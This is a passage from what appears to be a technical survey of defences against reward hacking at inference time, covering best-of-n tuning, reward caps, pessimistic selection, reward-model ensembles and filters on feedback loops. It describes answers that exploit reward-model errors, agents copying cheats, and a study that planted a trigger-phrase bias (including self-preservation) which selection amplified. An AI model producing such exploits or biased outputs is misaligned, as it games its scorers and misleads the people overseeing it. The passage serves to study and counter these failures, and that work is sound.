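In the constructed example, suppose best-of-64 caps scores at the 80th percentile and breaks ties at random. It then picks a random answer from the top fifth, and the average true reward is 0.66, higher than uncapped best-of-$n$ achieves at any $n$. Any cap between the 50th and 80th percentiles gives at least 0.65. A cap at the 90th percentile gives only 0.46, about the same as no selection, because half the answers above that cap are exploits.

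*Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested reward caps in methods that steer a model while it writes. In one of these, ARGS, the reward model scores the text so far with each of the ten most likely next tokens added. ARGS multiplies each score by a reward strength, adds the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. GPT-4 compared the steered answers with answers from the unsteered model. At high reward strengths without a cap, the steered answers lost more than 60% of the time. Caps of 5 and 2 both did better, and with a cap of 2 there was no sign of reward hacking.

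A cap also discards real differences in quality. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the best bounded reward, treating the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Here the developer chooses a reward between 0 and $B$, and the language model responds with the corresponding tilted distribution. The best choice gives $B$ to every answer above a threshold $m$ and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold must equal the average original reward of the resulting distribution, because making an answer more likely raises that average only if the answer's original reward is above it.

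The threshold differs between prompts, and the method estimates it by bisection from about ten candidates. In practice, the method uses a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a sudden jump at the threshold, so that tiny score differences don't change an answer's reward from 0 to $B$. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B on questions from Reddit. The unsteered model scored 2.95. Controlled decoding, a second steering method, trains a small network to predict the finished answer's reward.

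| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Plain cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Smooth threshold at the average | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Smooth Stackelberg threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The reward model used for steering also produced these scores, so they are proxy rewards. In head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4, the Stackelberg version won or tied 67% of the time against the original reward. Two equally good methods would also reach 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties, so this is limited evidence that the Stackelberg version is better. Scores from other reward models are a more independent test. The Stackelberg version still came first on these, but its lead over the original reward ranged from 0.31 points to only 0.06. The lead was smallest for a pair of reward models that ranked the same answer first out of ten for just 20% of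 prompts.

The theory behind the threshold assumes that the original reward measures what the user wants. If it doesn't, the threshold rule gives answers that exploit its errors the same maximum bonus as the best honest ones. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward is bounded by $B$, steering can move the answers by at most $B$ times the reward strength times the number of tokens. But that limit is 640 nats for 128 tokens, a bound of 10 and the strength of 0.5 used with ARGS, while best-of-a-million moves the answers by less than 13 nats.

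### Where the true rewards come from

Calibration depends on accurate measurements of true reward. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a language model judge or a larger reward model. Random errors in the measurements average out, but errors shared with the proxy do not. If the judge also overrates exploit answers, the measured true reward keeps rising with $n$, and HedgeTune returns a setting with stronger selection. This is a realistic worry, because the graders in Alexander's experiment largely missed six of seven planted faults.

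Reliable checks exist for mathematics and some programming tasks. A developer who can run such a check on every request can use it to select answers directly, so calibration is most useful when true rewards are available but impractical to collect for every request.

### One setting for many prompts

A setting that is best on average can work very badly for some prompts. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly on 95% of prompts and has the fault from the constructed example on the other 5%. As $n$ increases from 4 to 64, the average true reward over all prompts rises steadily from 0.79 to 0.94, and HedgeTune finds no peak. Over the same range, the average true reward on the affected prompts falls from 0.62 to 0.04.

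Calibrating separately for each kind of task helps when a reward model's faults depend on the task, as they did for the reward models that worked in mathematics and failed in code. It doesn't help when the faults depend on the individual prompt. The Stackelberg threshold adapts to each prompt without any true rewards, but without them it can't detect whether the reward model is reliable on that prompt.

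Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so pooling prompts also requires calculating percentiles within each prompt, which takes many answers per prompt. Khalaf and colleagues avoided this problem in their artificial test by using a single prompt.

### Tuning inside a loop

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on single rounds of selection. In a loop, each round changes the right setting for the next. HedgeTune correctly recommends best-of-4 in the constructed example, but a second idealised round at that setting leaves the answers worse than no selection. Running HedgeTune again on the second round's answers would give $n=1$, meaning that selection should stop.

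If the number of rounds is known in advance, the developer can divide the total selection strength among them. In the idealised loop, two rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to one round of best-of-4. With soft selection, strengths add across rounds, so each of four rounds could use a quarter of the best single-round $\lambda$ if the scores keep their original scale. Real loops follow these formulas only roughly.

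The alternative is to recalibrate as the loop runs, which requires fresh true rewards every time. Wang and colleagues keep the SLOP weights fixed after calibration and say the weights need updating when the failure modes shift. The right weights can depend greatly on which model wrote the answers. In their results, Gemma's score had a weight of 4.7 for solutions by Phi-3.5 and −9.4 for solutions by Qwen2. A loop presumably changes the answers less than switching to another model does, but it shifts them towards higher-scoring answers.

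Over repeated rounds of selection, a cap can preserve true reward better than a tuned $n$, as long as the cap stays at a fixed score. After one idealised round with a cap at the original 80th percentile, all the remaining answers are tied, so further rounds change nothing and the average true reward stays at 0.66. If the developer instead resets the cap to the 80th percentile of the current answers, the second cap lies at the original 96th percentile. Only exploit answers reach it, and with a large pool the true reward drops to almost zero.

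Even a fixed cap doesn't prevent reward hacking in a loop that puts answers back into the prompt. Reward-filtered sampling already treats all answers that pass its threshold alike when selecting which to keep, but many runs in the example with a careful and a gaming policy still settled on the gaming one.

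## Distrusting high scores on unusual answers

HedgeTune and capped rewards treat all high scores the same way, even when an answer is unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Pessimism*, a principle from reinforcement learning, discounts a high score when the reward model has little basis for it. Some pessimistic methods limit how much selection can raise any answer's probability, while others examine the answer or compare several scores for it.

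### How a small average error can do great harm

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse selection in terms of two quantities. One is coverage, $C$, the average ratio of target to reference probabilities, which also determined how many draws the filtered loop needs. The other is the reward error,

$$\varepsilon_r=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r_p-r_t)^2\big]}$$

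which is the typical difference between proxy reward $r_p$ and true reward $r_t$ on the reference policy's answers. Both rewards run from 0 to 1 here.

A reward model with $\varepsilon_r=0.05$ may be off by 0.5 on one answer in a hundred and exactly right on the rest. If the target policy gives only the misjudged answers, coverage $C$ is 100 and the reward model's error on the target's answers is $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_r=0.5$. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that relies on samples, their probabilities and their scores will in some cases fall short of the target's average true reward by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_r$, however many answers it draws.

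For best-of-n, they prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon_r}+\varepsilon_r\sqrt{n}$$

The part with $C/n$ shrinks as $n$ grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The part with $\sqrt{n}$ grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If the reward model's errors are on those answers, the average squared error can also be $n$ times as large.

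At the best $n$, the shortfall is about $(C\varepsilon_r^2)^{1/3}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can't do better in general. Cutting the reward error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the unavoidable shortfall by a factor of 1,000 but improves the guarantee for best-of-n only by a factor of 100. The problem is that $n$ controls both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the top score.

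### Linear weights

Huang and colleagues' own method, *inference-time pessimism*, separates the two. It aims for the distribution that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_p]-\beta\cdot\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^{2}\right]$$

The penalty is half the chi-squared divergence, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Because it squares the ratio, it heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers. Making a one-in-10,000 answer 1,000 times as likely adds about 50 units to this penalty but only 0.6 nats to the KL divergence.

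In the solution, each answer's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a weight that grows linearly with its score above a cut-off $c$:

$$w(y)=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r_p(y)-c}{\beta}\right)$$

The cut-off is the value that makes the average weight 1. For the five answers from the beginning, all equally likely under the reference policy, $\beta=0.2$ gives a cut-off of 0.375. The last column shows exponential weights with $\lambda=4.7$, which give the same average proxy reward, 0.77.

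| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Linear weight | Chance | Chance with exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 2.2% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 12.5% | 9.1% |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.625 | 32.5% | 23.3% |
| E (exploit) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.625 | 52.5% | 59.7% |
| **Average true reward** | | | | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The linear rule still returns the exploit answer more than half the time. A smaller $\beta$ makes this worse, and at 0.04 or below the rule always returns E.

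For a real language model, the method approximates this distribution by rejection sampling:

1. Draw $n$ answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off that makes their average weight 1.
3. Go through a second batch of $n$ answers in order, and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, $(1-c)/\beta$.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or one further random draw if the method accepts none.

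In the example, the largest possible weight is 3.125. The method accepts E 84% of the time it comes up, D 52%, C 20%, B 4% and A never, so it needs about three draws on average to accept an answer.

Drawing more samples makes the cut-off more accurate and reduces the chance that the method accepts no answer, but it doesn't change the target distribution. With $\beta=0.2$, no answer is more than six times as likely under this distribution as it was before, so the method would return an exploit answer that turns up once in 10,000 draws at most six times in 10,000. Best-of-10,000 would return the same answer 63% of the time if it had the top score.

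Huang and colleagues' guarantee does not depend on $n$ once $n$ is large enough. With $\beta=\varepsilon_r/\sqrt{C}$, the shortfall is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_r$, which matches the limit for all methods. They call this property "scaling-monotonic", but it only limits how large the shortfall can be. If the method does better than this bound with few samples, more samples can still make it worse.

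The right $\beta$ also depends on coverage and reward error, which developers rarely know. In the constructed example where the top 5% of answers are worthless, $\beta=0.13$ gives an average true reward of 0.65, slightly above the highest average best-of-n reaches (0.62). With $\beta=0.01$ the average is 0.38, which is worse than no selection.

### Tests with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers to each question in three benchmarks and repeatedly drew subsets from them. They compared best-of-8,192 with inference-time pessimism at its best $\beta$. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K, relative to a single random answer. The standard errors are about 2 percentage points.

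| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM (8 billion) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism prevented the harm from the weakest reward model but also reduced the benefit from the strongest. On the harder MATH benchmark, the same language model lost 20% of its accuracy with OASST under best-of-n and gained 10% under pessimism. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error.

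The comparison favours pessimism, because the team tuned $\beta$ but kept $n$ at 8,192. With a well-chosen $n$, best-of-n did about as well. Huang and colleagues explain that when answers are simply right or wrong, a natural target is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If a tenth of answers are correct, each correct answer is ten times as likely under this target as under the reference policy. The ratio is the same for every answer the target can give, so its average equals its maximum. The team proves that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case. Its theoretical disadvantage arises when the target raises the probability of a few answers far more than the rest, so these tests could hardly show it.

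### Winning more often or scoring higher on average

Block, one of Huang's co-authors, has since argued that the case against best-of-n depends on what the developer wants. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success by *win rate*, the probability that the chosen answer is better than a random one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. Suppose every reference answer has a true reward of 0.5. A method whose answers always have a true reward of 0.6 wins every comparison, while one whose answers have a true reward of 1.0 half the time and 0.4 otherwise wins only half, despite its higher average of 0.7.

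Their analysis also changes how to measure the reward model's errors and the distance to the target.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate |
| Reward model's error | Average squared difference from the true reward | How often it disagrees with the true reward about two random answers |
| Distance to the target | Average probability ratio | Amount of the target's probability in excess of $M$ times the reference policy's |
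| Best-of-n with the best $n$ | Can fall well short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with a very large $n$ | Can be harmful | Can be harmful |

The two results are compatible. For answers that are simply right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent goals, and both analyses find tuned best-of-n close to optimal. The goals differ when quality comes in degrees. A developer who wants people to prefer the new answers more often has good reason to use win rate, which also fits the way reward models learn from comparisons. But under win rate a disastrous answer counts as only one loss, so average reward is the better goal when a few answers could do serious harm. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a good average reward.

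For large $n$, they also propose simply drawing $n$ answers and returning a random one from the top $1/M$ by score, which amounts to the percentile cap from the previous section. In the constructed example, best-of-4 wins 66% of the time and best-of-64 wins 6%, while a random answer from the top fifth of a large pool wins 70%. This method removes the danger of a large $n$, but the developer still has to choose $M$.

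According to another theorem in the paper, inference-time pessimism can be worse than this rule by an arbitrarily large factor when the goal is win rate, even with the best $\beta$. Linear weights depend on the gaps between scores, which don't affect win rate. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the difference matters in practice.

### Recognising an unusual answer

The linear rule uses only an answer's score, so it gives an ordinary answer and a bizarre one the same weight if their scores are equal. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the rule too conservative because it also holds back good answers that are only slightly unusual. Their method, *caution*, lowers each answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer looks.

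A reward model converts an answer into long lists of numbers in its intermediate layers before it produces a score. Caution trains a second, smaller network to predict one of these lists, using typical answers from the language model. The predictions should be close for similar answers and further off for unfamiliar ones. At inference, the method subtracts the squared prediction error:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=r_p(x,y)-w\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

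Here $T$ is the list from the reward model, $P$ is the prediction and $w$ is the strength of the penalty. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training needs only prompts and sampled answers, without labels for which answers are correct. The idea reverses "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, where an agent gets a bonus for situations it predicts badly, to encourage it to explore them.

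Yu, Wu and Block tested caution on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with OASST as the reward model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training questions. The first number in each cell is the best accuracy at any $n$ up to 512, and the second is the accuracy at $n=512$.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
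| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution gained 9.6 percentage points at $n=512$, and its best result was 3.3 points above the reward model's best. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar-looking answer worked best. The results are good evidence that the penalty limits the damage from a weak reward model, but little evidence about whether it would improve a strong one.

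The penalty depends on what the reward model has learned. When the prediction target was a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at $n=512$ never exceeded 75%. A larger predictor matched the reward model's lists more closely but did slightly worse than most of the small ones, apparently because it predicted the lists for unfamiliar answers too well.

Yu, Wu and Block illustrate the effect with a question about laundry. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. But the solution also failed to give its final number in the required format, so some of the benefit of caution may come from detecting formatting errors, which a simple program could also do.

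Another way to find unusual answers is to compare the samples with each other. MBR-BoN, a method by Jinnai and colleagues, combines the proxy reward with an answer's closeness to the rest of the pool. (MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, which means choosing the answer with the least expected loss. Here the loss is the answer's average distance from the others.) The method needs no extra training, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of $n$, and a pool of 512 has about 131,000 pairs. Yu, Wu and Block consider this impractical even for moderate pools. Closeness also doesn't protect against an exploit that is common in the pool, because answers that share the exploit are close to one another.

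### Adapting to the scores of each prompt

Caution and inference-time pessimism use the same strength of distrust for every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it based on how a prompt's scores are distributed near the maximum of 1. The method is "optimistic" when high scores are rare, favouring them strongly, and becomes pessimistic when many answers score near the maximum. The paper calls this second case a heavy tail, but does not mean the rare, enormous errors discussed earlier.

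The method takes the top $K$ of $n$ scores, with $K$ about $\sqrt{n}$, and estimates

$$\hat\kappa=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score. This is the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values, and it is larger when scores crowd towards 1. The method then sets

$$\alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}$$

and chooses among the answers with weights $\big(1+(\alpha-1)\,r_p/\tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, where $\tau$ controls the overall strength. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as in soft best-of-n. At $\alpha=2$ they are linear. With $\tau=0.1$, an answer that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely as one that scores 0.5 under exponential weights, 2.5 times at $\alpha=1.5$ and 1.7 times under linear weights.

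Hsu and colleagues tested pools of up to 1,024 answers on three benchmarks with checkable answers and on AlpacaFarm, where a reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward. In their plots, the true reward from best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually falls as $n$ grows, while the true reward from the linear rule levels off early. Best-of-Tails reaches a higher true reward than the linear rule and does not decline as $n$ grows further.

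The early levelling-off may partly reflect how they define the linear rule. Their formula leaves out the cut-off that Huang and colleagues subtract from every score, although the exact solution includes it. Without the cut-off, the ratio between two answers' weights can't exceed the ratio between their scores. In the five-answer example, E's chance could never exceed a third, whereas inference-time pessimism can raise it to any level by lowering $\beta$.

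A more basic objection is that the distribution of scores doesn't show whether the scores are right. In the constructed example, where scores are percentiles, $\hat\kappa$ is about 1 for a large pool whether the top 5% of answers are excellent or worthless. Gui and colleagues likewise found that the spread of the top scores predicted harmful selection no better than chance. Hsu and colleagues usually set $\kappa_0$ to the median of $\hat\kappa$ across prompts, so about half the prompts get the more pessimistic treatment however good the reward model is. They also warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can be misleading when the score distribution has several peaks.

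### Rare answers that deserve their scores

The main drawback of pessimism is that it penalises unusual answers even when they are excellent. Suppose a language model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model always gives the correct solution the top score. Best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. Inference-time pessimism with $\beta=0.2$ returns it at most 0.6% of the time, even with a million samples. Caution could also penalise the solution if its original approach makes it look unlike typical answers.

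In theory, the remedy is to reduce $\beta$ as the reward model improves. But a developer who doesn't know how accurate the reward model is on rare answers can't tell from a high score whether a rare answer is unusually good or exploits an error in the model. It may be better to use the penalty to decide which answers to check. If an answer has a high score and a large penalty, a person or a slower verifier could examine it before the system discards it.

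### When reward models share an error

Developers can also look for disagreement among reward models. They can train several models separately, forming an *ensemble*, and rank answers by a pessimistic lower bound, such as the average score minus the standard deviation. Suppose three reward models score an honest answer 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72, and an exploit answer 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The exploit has the higher average, 0.75, but the honest answer ranks first because its lower bound is 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the exploit. If all three models had the same weakness and scored the exploit about 0.9, the exploit would rank first.

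Reward models often learn from similar data, and the language model itself can introduce a shared bias. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to link quality with an irrelevant habit. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they trained a reward model on its choices. Given two new answers with similar content, the reward model preferred the one mentioning "AI" 77% of the time. As $n$ rose from 1 to 16, the share of selected answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 20% to 60%.

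Hahm and colleagues repeated the test with three methods meant to make reward models more robust. InfoRM is designed to discard irrelevant information, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds training data intended to separate real quality from irrelevant features. With all three, the share of biased answers rose with $n$ in nearly the same way. WARM is the closest to an ensemble, but it produces a single score, so there is no disagreement to penalise and the experiment didn't test lower bounds directly.

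Replacing the reward model didn't help either. Four publicly available reward models preferred answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar, but selecting with them also increased the bias, because the biased answers were actually better. When Hahm and colleagues trained a version whose biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias didn't grow. When the answers differed slightly in quality, the bias rose from 11% to 33%.

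This is a problem for pessimism in general, because biased answers made up 42% of the model's output on prompts with the trigger phrase, so a penalty for unusual answers would be unlikely to single them out. The same procedure also amplified brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation, which would matter much more than a stray keyword. However, the researchers deliberately built the link between bias and quality into the model, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links.

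### What a reward model has to learn

These defences take the reward model as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a learner can use labelled examples alone to learn to select answers well enough. In their setting, each answer is either acceptable or not. For each training prompt, the learner sees $k$ sampled answers and which of them are acceptable, which is more information than a single preference provides. It must then pick an acceptable answer from $k$ samples for a new prompt.

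Whether this is possible depends on the *reward class*, the set of reward functions that might be the true one. Suppose we have a list of prompts, each with a pair of answers, and however we choose one winner from each pair, some function in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the other answers. Then knowing the winners of some pairs gives no information about the rest. The *alignment dimension* is the length of the longest such list, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable for selection exactly when this number is finite.

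Selection can be much easier than learning accurate scores. If answer A is always acceptable and answer B is acceptable on an unpredictable half of prompts, nobody can learn to score B accurately on new prompts. But a system can still select well by returning A whenever A is in the pool, and B otherwise.

A pessimistic rule can find acceptable answers when a fixed score can't. Suppose answers to a question differ only in length, and all answers up to some unknown limit are acceptable. The limit varies unpredictably between questions, and the language model writes one answer just under it and another just over it, equally often. A right-or-wrong score learned in advance can't identify the acceptable answer to a new question. The shorter answer is always acceptable, and a pessimistic rule picks it because it is the only one that every reward function still under consideration rates as acceptable.

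Pessimism fails in another of their examples. Answer A is acceptable for every question except possibly one, and answer B is certainly acceptable for that one. Nobody knows which question is the exception. For any new question, A is unacceptable under some possible reward function and B is unacceptable under another, so a rule that allows only answers acceptable under all of them rejects both. Always returning A would be wrong on at most one question.

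The method that works for every learnable class is a tournament. A learned comparator judges every pair of answers in the pool, and the tournament selects the answer with the most wins. If the comparator is right about every pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer, the winner is always acceptable. This is because each acceptable answer beats all the unacceptable ones, and an unacceptable answer can beat only other unacceptable ones.

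The proof requires a very accurate comparator. If a tenth of samples are acceptable and the system may fail 5% of the time, the theorem requires 37 answers per prompt, which make 666 pairs. The guarantee holds if the comparator errs on fewer than about one random pair in 27,000. This is a worst-case requirement, but it is far above typical accuracy on held-out comparisons. The theory also assumes correct labels and a true reward that belongs to the class, so it doesn't cover a reward model trained on systematically wrong judgements.

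### Pessimism over several rounds

Extra samples are harmless under inference-time pessimism, but extra rounds of a reward feedback loop may do harm, because what counts as unusual can change if the selected answers become the reference policy for the next round. With $\beta=0.2$, the rule can make an answer up to six times as likely in one round. After five rounds the limit is $6^5=7{,}776$ times, enough in principle to turn a one-in-10,000 exploit into the most common answer.

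The limit stays at six if every round compares its answers with the original reference policy. Similarly, caution's predictor should keep penalising unfamiliar exploits if it is trained only on data from before the loop began. Retraining it on the loop's output would gradually make those exploits look familiar.

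## Controlling which answers re-enter the prompt

A developer running a loop can also control which answers the language model reads before it writes the next one. Rejecting more exploit answers has a threshold effect. If few enough get through, the loop recovers from its mistakes, but otherwise a few unlucky early answers can determine the outcome of the whole run.

### The ceiling from an imperfect checker

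An imperfect checker limits what extra sampling can achieve even without a loop. Suppose a model's answers to a question are correct with probability $p$, and a checker accepts correct answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The share of false positives among the accepted answers is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{\tau p+f(1-p)}$$

If 20% of answers are correct and the checker accepts 90% of those and 10% of the wrong ones, 31% of accepted answers are wrong. Drawing more answers makes it likelier that the checker accepts something, but it doesn't change this share. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this argument against the hope that weak models could match strong ones by resampling until their programs passed unit tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability that a randomly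 chosen accepted answer exists and is correct after $N$ draws:

$$S_N=\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p)$$

In the example this rises from 18% for one draw to 66% for ten, and never exceeds 69%.

Accepted answers have a lower accuracy ceiling on harder questions. With the same checker, 68% of accepted answers are wrong if only 5% of answers are correct. Easy questions also get an accepted answer early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues found this on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. When they weighted the harm of a wrong accepted program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even when they treated computation as free.

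They also found that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong. In a replication, Iyengar reports that tests accept a larger share of stronger models' wrong programs, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, the figure is 3%. A loop that improves the answers may therefore leave errors that are rarer but harder to catch.

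### Cautious scores and separate thresholds

Yu and colleagues point to two changes to the filter in their loop. One is to compare the threshold with a lower confidence bound of the reward instead of the reward itself. In the earlier example with three reward models, a threshold of 0.65 admits both the honest answer and the exploit if the filter uses average scores, but only the honest answer if it uses lower bounds. If the bound is too low, no answer passes and the loop becomes best-of-n, which makes no use of earlier answers but adds no new risk.

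The other change is to set a separate threshold for each question. The theorem already assumes separate thresholds, but the experiments used a single threshold for each benchmark. For each question, a developer could draw a batch of answers from the bare prompt and set the threshold at, say, the 80th percentile of their scores.

A percentile threshold for each question adjusts for difficulty, but it doesn't identify exploits. In the constructed example where the top 5% of answers are worthless, a quarter of the answers above the 80th percentile are exploits. Like keeping the top three answers, a percentile threshold admits at least one answer on every question, even if every answer is wrong. Requiring an answer to pass both a fixed threshold and the question's percentile threshold would be safer.

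Yu and colleagues tested neither change in their loop, and the tests of pessimistic scores in the previous section involved single selections. Some evidence supports adjusting thresholds, but it comes from independent attempts. Iyengar examined a model that scores software repairs and found it more lenient on easy issues, so a fixed threshold applies a looser standard to them. With only one attempt per issue, a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs with no second attempt to replace them. A planner calibrated on labelled examples used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

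The right threshold also depends on which model generates the answers. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19. Feeding answers back into the prompt changes the distribution of later answers, so a threshold tuned on the original prompt alone may become too lax.

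### How strict the filter has to be

The example with a careful and a gaming policy shows what a stricter filter can achieve. Suppose the filter still passes every good answer but blocks some of the exploits, and the prompt includes every answer that passes.

| Exploits blocked | Exploits among first kept answers | Exploits among kept answers once the gaming policy dominates | Runs that settle on the gaming policy |
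|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 94% | about 40% |
| 90% | 4% | 60% | about 2% |
| 97% | 1.3% | 31% | none |

Blocking 90% of exploits makes a bad start rare, but a run that reaches the gaming state tends to stay there, because the gaming policy writes so many exploits that they still make up most of the kept answers. An exploit shifts the odds by a factor of 30 and a good answer shifts them back by a factor of 5, so the two effects balance when 32% of kept answers are exploits. To get below that share, the filter must block about 97% of exploits, so that those it passes make up at most 0.95% of the gaming policy's answers, instead of 30%.

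These figures depend on how often exploits pass the filter compared with good answers. If a stricter filter also rejects half the good answers, it has to block more than 98% of exploits to make the gaming state unstable. Lower confidence bounds have this drawback because they can reject good but unusual answers.

A short history window makes the requirement much easier to meet. Suppose the prompt holds only the last three kept answers and all three are exploits. Without a stricter filter, it takes about 120 more kept answers on average before at most one of the three is an exploit. A filter that blocks 90% of exploits reduces this to about six. Over a very long run, it also reduces the share of prompts with two or three exploits from 88% to 0.5%. However, three answers may be too few to identify the best policy if the margin is small.

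### Filters tested in an agent's memory

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of filters on agents that store finished tasks and read the most similar ones before starting a new task. One agent answers questions about medical records by writing code, one plans a car's path and one classifies attacks on networked devices. All three used GPT-4o-mini in most experiments. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed successfully.

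| What enters the memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results a model judge accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The model judge helped greatly with medical records, but in the driving task it did worse than adding nothing to memory. There, the judge and the check against correct answers left almost the same number of records in memory (1,161 and 1,178), so the 14-point difference between them probably comes from which records they kept. The results are good evidence that a filter's accuracy matters in a loop, but less direct evidence about reward-filtered sampling, because the stored answers come from other tasks.

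A filter can also remove answers after they have been stored. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had worked poorly as examples for later tasks. Combined with selective addition, this raised the success rate by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything. In the two-policy example, a prompt with one good answer and one exploit gives the gaming policy a weight of 0.40. Removing the exploit lowers that weight to 0.02.

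Marking a bad answer as wrong works much less well than removing it. Most of Vaid's agents still copied cheats marked as rejected. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in honest reasoning in *Contextual Drag*. They put wrong solutions in the prompts of 11 models and told the models to check them first. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 6 percentage points on any of the four mathematics benchmarks. In a further test, open models still lost accuracy on most benchmarks when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. Having the model filter or rewrite the wrong solutions helped but did not fully restore accuracy.

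### A second scorer

Requiring a second scorer to accept each answer could block enough exploits to make the gaming state unstable. If each scorer blocks 90% of exploits and their errors are independent, together they block 99%, which is enough. But if the second scorer catches only half of the exploits the first one misses, together they block 95%, and the gaming state remains stable.

Language model judges rarely make independent errors. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. A majority vote over nine judge calls can make the accepted answers worse when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On MATH-500, the factors were 1.052 for wrong answers and 1.026 for correct ones, and nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems.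 On GPQA, voting cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 draws, raised success by 4.8 percentage points.

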